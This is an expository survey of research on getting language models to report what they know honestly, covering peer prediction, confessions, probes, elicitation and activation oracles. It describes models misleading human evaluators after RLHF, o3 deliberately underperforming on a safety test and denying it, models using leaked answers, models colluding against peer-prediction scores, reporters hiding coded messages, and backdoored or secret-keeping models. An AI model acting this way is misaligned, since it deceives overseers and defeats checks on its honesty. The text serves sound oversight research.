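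The reporter could still hide a message in a consistent story through details that have no bearing on anything people can see, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A story with 20 unrelated yes-or-no details of this kind has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions, and each can stand for a different message. Developers can avoid questions about the moon, but they can't avoid the problem entirely, because where tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone tampered with it. The reporter could use its answer to that last question as part of its code.

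The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this more complicated counterexample could defeat. That counterexample also assumes that a reporter can feasibly compute suitable stories quickly, which may be hard.

### Scoring answers against other models' answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, measures how much one answer helps someone predict another, whereas a consistency check usually tests whether the two agree. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models.

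Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, tries to predict their answers. Let A be one model's answer and B another's. The first model earns

log P(B | A) − log P(B),

where P(B) is the probability that the expert gives to B before it reads A, and P(B | A) is the probability afterwards. The method repeats this for different pairs and adds up the results. No one needs to know the correct answer.

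Suppose the question is whether a program has a bug, and the expert thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the second model will say yes. The first model says yes and points to a particular line. The expert raises its estimate to 80 percent, and the second model does say yes. The first model earns log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 using natural logarithms. If its answer had misled the expert into lowering the estimate to 40 percent, the first model would have lost about 0.22.

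Qiu and colleagues state a theorem about models that maximise this reward. It assumes that the models and the experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under that assumption, no model can raise its expected reward by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher average reward. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs and gives an approximate version of the result when there are many models and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population.

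In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then tried to reverse the effect. They used questions from 85 subjects but withheld the correct answers from the training. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Training the model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores restored most of the model's lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

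Peer prediction also seems to work well across large differences in ability. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, including when it exceeded 100 times.

This could help with inaccessible information because the score depends on more than what the evaluator sees. Suppose a room looks normal on camera but the diamond is gone half the time, and several models know whether it is there. If they all answer honestly, the expert can predict the others' answers from one model's answer, and that model scores log 2, or about 0.69. If they all say "safe" every time, the expert can already predict their answers, so each model scores zero.

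But in the second case, a single model that becomes honest still earns nothing, because the expert can predict the other answers without its help. Training that starts with a group of human simulators may therefore never move away from them. The models could also earn 0.69 by all saying "safe" when the diamond is gone and "gone" when it is safe, if the expert has learned to expect this. Qiu and colleagues leave this kind of collusion as an open problem, since their theorems cover the case where one model deceives while the rest are honest.

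Their experiment also involved an easier task than finding hidden facts. People could check the answers to the questions, and the model could already answer many of them before the researchers taught it to deceive. It did not have to learn to put into words something it had never been rewarded for reporting.

### Telling the model how strong the oversight is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose describing the evaluator to the model. Each training prompt includes a label describing how reliable or biased the feedback will be. After training, developers use a label that describes an ideal evaluator and hope the model will behave as such an evaluator would want.

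Some researchers argue that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. For example, developers may know that their evaluators often overlook chairs hidden behind tables, even if the developers don't know which rooms contain hidden chairs. They can label the feedback with that weakness, so that the model associates its mistaken answers with this kind of evaluator rather than with every question about chairs.

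In one experiment on political bias, the researchers trained a small language model on answers written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labeled each answer with its viewpoint. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED". For comparison, they trained one version without labels and another with labels assigned at random.

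The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The label gives the evaluator's suggestibility, s, as a percentage. The rewards are:

- If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and s for agreeing.
- If the user is right, the model earns 0 for saying the answer is wrong, and either 1 or s, whichever is larger, for agreeing.

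In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, with labels from 33 to 100 percent. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned more reward than correcting it when s was above 1, and less when s was below 1. Because s averaged 1, a model given no labels would have earned no extra reward overall by correcting the user. The test used a label of 0 percent.

| Result (percent) | Before training | No labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
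|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers about politics | 82.0 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| Wrongly agreeing with the user about a sum | 47.4 | 47.9 | 47.6 | 21.6 |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 |

In the political experiment, correct labels reduced the harm from biased training data but left the model less even-handed than before. The researchers caution that related AI models wrote the training answers and graded the results, which may have favoured some versions. In the arithmetic experiment, six of nine training runs learned to follow the labels closely, and the other three remained sycophantic.

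The researchers knew the correct sums and based the arithmetic rewards on them. They rewarded honest corrections whenever the label was below about 67 percent, and tested whether the model would still correct users when the label was zero. If nobody could detect a theft, no evaluator in training could reward the model for reporting it, whatever the label. The method gives the model information about the evaluator but doesn't help the evaluator detect more. An honest report would depend on the model generalizing from imperfect evaluators to one absent from its training.

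A similar proposal in the ELK contest was to train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers and tag each judgement with the overseer's level. The Alignment Research Center had objected that the model might learn to predict what the real training process would produce for each tag. The model could then behave badly when given a tag that the process could never have produced, or it could treat the tag as an accident.

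Harris and colleagues discuss the same difficulty. They expect a model to take even an unfamiliar label partly at face value, because labels will have been a useful source of information about evaluators throughout training. They are uncertain about this and say it needs more study.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After a model answers a user, developers can ask it for a confession, a separate report in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

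A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that rewards the model for reporting itself and lets it keep what it gained by cheating.

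In one example, the user asked for a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without being sure the counts were right. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations it failed to report would be higher, because the 4.4 percent is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. For example, if it broke its instructions in 44 percent of cases, it would have failed to report one violation in ten. According to OpenAI, most of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

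The training doesn't require anyone to know whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI says this can work because a model can usually give a true account with evidence more easily than it can invent a false one that satisfies the judge. Christiano's argument about the instrumental policy is a reason to doubt this, since a model that understands its judge well could give whichever account scores better.

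OpenAI tested the assumption by using a weaker model to score both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the weak judge rated the answers higher while a stronger evaluator rated them lower. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation. It could have exploited the judge in its confessions too, but telling the truth was apparently an easier way to score well. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it.

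Much of the behaviour in these tests leaves evidence that a judge could check. For example, a judge can check a confession that a sentence has the wrong number of words by counting them. The reward still depends on what the judge can see, so the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about feedback on behaviour also applies to confessions.

A confession about what the model believed is harder to check. Suppose a model knows that an intruder entered a datacentre and altered the surveillance logs, but tells the user that nobody came in. To confess honestly, the model would have to admit that its answer contradicted what it knew. It could instead claim that the answer was honest and cite the altered logs as evidence. If the judge sees only those logs, the false confession may well score higher.

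## Experiments on what language models know and report

To test whether a model's confession about the datacentre was honest, an experimenter would need to know whether an intruder had got in. Every experiment on honesty requires knowing the truth, so nobody can directly test whether models report facts that nobody can check. Researchers instead use questions whose answers they know, and withhold those answers from part of the experiment, such as the people who score the model or the method for recovering what it knows.

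Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that in a field where human experts struggled, researchers would have nothing to measure progress against. They describe sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, people without medical training might question a model about X-rays, and radiologists could then grade its answers. Good answers would show that the method of questioning can work for people who cannot check the answers themselves. But the test still concerns accessible facts, because the radiologists can check them.

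### Whether honesty carries over to unchecked questions

In 2021, Christiano proposed a set of experiments in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Suppose a model such as GPT-3 has learned to predict both English and French text, and developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check its answers about definitions and grammar, but not about a speaker's tone. The model has some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The developers train it to answer questions about definitions and grammar and then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers grade the answers.

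The design distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that fails to report it. If the model can predict what an angry French speaker will say next but gives a wrong answer about her mood, its ability to report what it knows has not transferred. Some kinds of question are harder than others, so Christiano suggested testing two models on the same kind of question after training only one of them on it. If the trained model got 90 percent of the tone questions right and the other got 70 percent, the 20-point difference would measure the effect of the missing training.

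He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalize better from thousands of varied examples. He thought developers would face a few large jumps like these. They might go from questions that careful people answer correctly to questions that people answer correctly only after very thorough analysis, and then to questions that people always get wrong.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough, and suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Even someone who knows no French can see that a dictionary definition does not answer "Is she angry or sad?" Rewarding plausibility would leave models that either tell the truth or make things up convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that the reward would make answers much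 more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and so might hide the problem without fixing it.

Christiano's main concern was that the model has already read text resembling honest answers about French, but not text resembling convincing inventions about it, so honesty might be easier to learn in this experiment than it would be for facts that no human knows. A model that had learned the computer game StarCraft by playing it, without reading about it, would be a better test. He also did not expect systems like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy. If they generalized badly, the cause would probably be something more ordinary, and if they generalized well, the instrumental policy would become the main remaining reason for pessimism.

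*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, offered a general method for studying such questions. Researchers train a stronger model on the imperfect answers of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisor. They then measure how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the stronger model would reach with correct answers is closed. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, and the stronger model scores 80 after training on the supervisor's answers but would score 90 after training on correct ones, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. The method tests the argument about the instrumental policy only if the stronger model could learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, because otherwise it would gain nothing by trying to copy them.

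### Training a model on its own answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left out the supervisor altogether. Their method looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model itself, and then trains the model on those labels. It gives each set a score of

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives to that label given the other labelled examples, I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the contradiction term, the method could score well by labelling everything "true". The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It adds or changes one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change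 only if the score rises.

The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on external labels. The external labels were the correct answers, except in the third row, where they came from ordinary human annotators.

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels (%) | Accuracy with the model's own labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 77.0 |
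| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The blog-post experiment comes closest to the case that worried Christiano. Five annotators judged 100 test pairs and were right only 60 percent of the time. The model had learned the relevant patterns from ordinary text, without anyone planting them. The researchers could still grade the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Prompting the model with its own labels brought out its full ability, but prompting it with the annotators' labels did not.

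The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since a poem's quality has nothing to do with whether it mentions the sun.

This is a serious limit for inaccessible information, because labels can fit together without being true. A human simulator's answers also fit together, so they could score very well. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against this worry, because the model's labels matched the facts much more often than popular belief would have. But corrections of these misconceptions are in print, and the model could have learned the facts from them.

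Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the worry more directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared several methods that use no correct answers with methods that are trained on easy questions and then tested on hard ones. Some methods prompted the model, and others used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and gives a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true.

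In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from a pair. The researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the methods seem to have detected whichever feature was most prominent in the model. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts.

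In another test, on rare events, the methods had to rank harmful sequences of computer commands below safe ones. The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence above a random harmful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained separately on easy labelled statements about which of two things was larger reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

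The methods were also overconfident. When they were given a mixture of mathematics and claims about political values, their predictions were about as confident for the value claims as for the mathematics, even though the value claims had no agreed answer. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these datasets were artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model. They could see each failure because they had the correct answers. Their main warning is that developers who use methods like those they tested to look for crimes that people would not notice will have no answers to compare with, and may learn that a method has failed only when something goes badly wrong.

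Other studies of probes also found that transfer depends on the kind of question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalize reasonably well from limited supervision. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in a 70-billion-parameter model. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind it was trained on. Probes for five types of truth also transferred well to one another's types, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on another type of lie scored about 0.28 AUROC on the five types of truth, which means they usually ranked false statements above true ones.

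A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which shows that a common signal existed, though the separate probes had not found it. Transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds was also better in models without chat training, so chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make the model represent sycophancy less like the other kinds. For facts that nobody can check, developers would have to hope that the signal they found was the common one.

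### Whether approval rewards convincing mistakes

Jiaxin Wen had earlier led a study of the effects of training models for human approval, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on tasks with known answers and compared each model before and after training.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One version of the reward imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was based on users' general preferences between chatbots on a public website. In the programming task, a model wrote code. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest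 tests for the problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

The researchers then recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

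| Measure | Reading, reward for this task | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9, 58.5 | 40.8, 48.2 | 31.3, 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0, 65.1 | 46.7, 70.2 | Rise of 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more correct. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but were still wrong.

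Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, so the experiment supports the claim that training leads models to exploit an evaluator's predictable mistakes. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because these models had about 7 billion parameters and may often not have known the right answer. A model that argues well for whatever answer it chooses would produce similar results.

The facts were accessible too, since people with unlimited time had established the correct answers and the evaluators might have found them with a few more hours. If people accept more mistakes about a passage they can read, there is little reason to expect them to accept fewer about things they can't see, but the experiment did not test this.

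Models trained against AI judges showed a similar pattern in the experiments with debate and confessions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of newer models withholding information. In one case, OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety test and then denied it. In others, models used leaked test answers without saying so. These cases show concealment, but they do not show that a reward for human approval caused it.

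### Search, design and looking inside

In his *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint thought the root of the problem was judging a model by its outputs alone. He compared machine learning to a factory where one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another returns only a score. He argued that people have to see how a model reaches its answers to know whether it is honest.

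Christiano had similarly suggested in his original post that even a crude understanding of what a model was doing might be enough to tell the intended policy from the instrumental one, though he knew of no concrete proposal for gaining that understanding. Flint wanted to go further and rely less on search. Engineers design aeroplanes and toothbrushes from principles they understand, and he saw no reason why AI should be different.

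Christiano replied that success elsewhere was a reason for hope, but that in AI, search was beating design badly. He added that "design" meant little more than "find some way to do it", since nobody had a competitive design to copy. He was more optimistic about the future, when AI systems might do the designing with large amounts of computing power. For the time being, he would prepare for the case in which developers kept using search. If that looked hopeless, he would turn to design, and he hoped to have hard evidence by then to persuade others to do the same.

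Commenters doubted that design and search could be separated. One pointed out that even a system with a fully understood design would change when it read a book, and that what it learned would come from a search, not from its designers. Another, who worked on an AI design with a human-readable learning algorithm, said that the problem of inaccessible information was still very hard. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would probably still search for explanations and plans. He wanted developers to design the system itself instead of searching for one that works, as they do now.

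Under Christiano's more modest suggestion, developers can find a model by search and then examine it, so they do not need a new way to build AI. Several groups have tested whether examining a model recovers answers it does not give.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues trained models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when "Bob" did. In one of their 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A model shown 31 + 24 = 65 should answer "true" for Bob and "false" for Alice. They trained eight language models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

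They then trained probes on the models' activity when answering for Alice. Such a probe might learn to detect the correct answer or whatever the model is about to say. These are the same for Alice, so the training data fit both kinds of probe, just as correct training answers fit both a direct translator and a human simulator. The two differ when the model answers for Bob. Probes that read the middle layers of the network usually kept tracking the correct answer, even when the model gave the wrong one. Probes that read the later layers were less predictable.

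The hardest test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for evaluation. A baseline that followed Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one that followed Alice's had 0.87. The best type of probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89 percent when the evaluation questions were no harder than the training questions. The researchers also built a detector that looked for unusual patterns of activity, trained without any wrong answers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

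Probes that learned without labels did much worse when the researchers trained them on a mix of all the examples. One type recovered 15 percent of the gap and another recovered 36 percent. The better results therefore depended on having some answers that people could trust.

The study shows that a network can represent the correct answer internally while it outputs a different one. But training had rewarded these models for giving Alice the correct answer, so they had already learned to turn what they knew into "true" or "false". Christiano was worried about knowledge that training never teaches a model to turn into an answer. A probe might have more trouble detecting that kind of knowledge.

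### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of information and deny having it. One family gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction, and the third answers questions in a way that fits the user's gender. The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked the third family questions whose best answer depended on the user's gender, and the models did about as well as a model without this training that had been told the gender.

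A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. Some of the methods for helping it were "black-box", using only the audited model's inputs and outputs. Others were "white-box" and examined that model's internal activity. The best black-box methods changed the form of the conversation so that the audited model no longer answered as it had in training. With these, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the second and third families. White-box methods helped less, though fairly consistently. On direct questions about the secret word, each method was largely ineffective on its own.

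The researchers also gave the auditor the same kind of internal information from models without the secrets. It helped slightly in the second family, where the original model could already decode some instructions, but otherwise made no difference or misled the auditor. The useful signal had therefore come from the secret rather than the method.

White-box methods can miss a model's secret, and this weakness matters beyond this experiment. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activity at that moment may contain nothing about it. Finding out what information a model has about a theft may require examining it during a task that requires that information, such as predicting the camera footage.

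Researchers can also try to make the model more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this on a variety of models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception worked best. Here too, the researchers needed cases in which they already had reason to think the model believed something other than what it said.

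### Putting a model's activity into words

A probe answers one question that researchers have chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's internal activity as input and answer any question about it in ordinary language. In their main example, a model plays a game where it must get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle reports both the aim of the game and the word. Oracles trained on narrow sets of tasks often generalized well to unfamiliar ones, and more varied training improved them further.

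An oracle of this kind resembles the reporter in the ELK report and can fail in a similar way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may use the activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text. Suppose a model reads "Anna put the key under the mat", and researchers ask the oracle where the key is. It can say "under the mat" by reconstructing the sentence, without detecting anything the model has concluded for itself. If the model had inferred from other clues that Anna was lying, such an oracle could miss that inference, as a human simulator misses the theft of the diamond.

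Part of the standard training may encourage this, since it rewards the oracle for predicting the words before or after the activity it receives. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests using better conversational data and giving the oracle activity from several layers at once, but says a better task for this part of the training would probably bring the largest gains.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from words a model might say. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer would alter the model's output now and later. For layer ℓ they calculate

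J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at position t in a text, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 texts. Suppose that nudging the activity in a certain direction makes the model more likely to say "fake" across many different texts. When the model's activity points in that direction, the lens lists "fake", even if the model is writing about something else.

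For example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the request or the reply. When researchers suppressed this small set of representations, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the distinction to the one between brain activity that people can describe and the much larger amount they cannot. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

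The lens also picked up things that the models had not stated. During safety tests, it sometimes listed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. In two models trained to misbehave, the lens found words related to the misbehaviour: "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code.

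The method can miss inaccessible information because it looks for representations that the model is ready to put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues find that most of the model's processing lies outside them. If a model has the impression that a supplier is lying, the lens might list words that express it. The impression might equally be part of processing that improves predictions but is never close to being put into words, which is the kind Christiano feared most. The basic version of the lens also lists only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would have difficulty with a concept that people have no word for.

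The researchers found that training could influence these representations. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when no one interrupted it, and removing the new representations mostly reversed the improvement. This suggests a link between what a model would say and how it acts. That link could also work against honest reporting, because rewarding a model for pleasing explanations might change the representations that researchers hoped to read.

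### Planted secrets and knowledge that models acquire themselves

Many of these experiments depend on knowledge or behaviour that the researchers planted in a model, and the results may not carry over to what models learn in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a probing method that had detected planted bad behaviour almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model that wrote flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. The method did no better than chance on models that had learned from ordinary feedback to mislead people.

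Planting a secret in a model can leave traces that make the secret easier to find. In an earlier draft of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, two of the three model families were trained on a few hundred examples that all concerned the secret. This biased the models' activity towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, and made white-box methods look unrealistically good. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the advantage shrank. They still caution that a secret from one short round of training may be easier to find than one that emerges over long, complicated training and might be spread more widely through the network.

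A planted secret is also something that people can name. The researchers told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, such as a word or the user's gender, and for gender the auditor had only two options. Someone examining a model for knowledge that people lack may not know what to ask. The model's concepts may also differ from human ones, and experiments with a secret word don't test for that.

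Knowledge that a model picked up by itself makes a better test, provided researchers can check the answers another way. The blog posts met both conditions, since the model had learned to recognise the writers' gender from ordinary text and the writers had recorded it themselves. Christiano suggested another case, a model that learns to play the board game Go and separately learns to answer questions in English. Researchers would train it to answer some kinds of question about its games but hold back others, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead. Strong players could grade its answers to the held-back questions. If the model had read nothing about Go, it could not answer by repeating what people had written.
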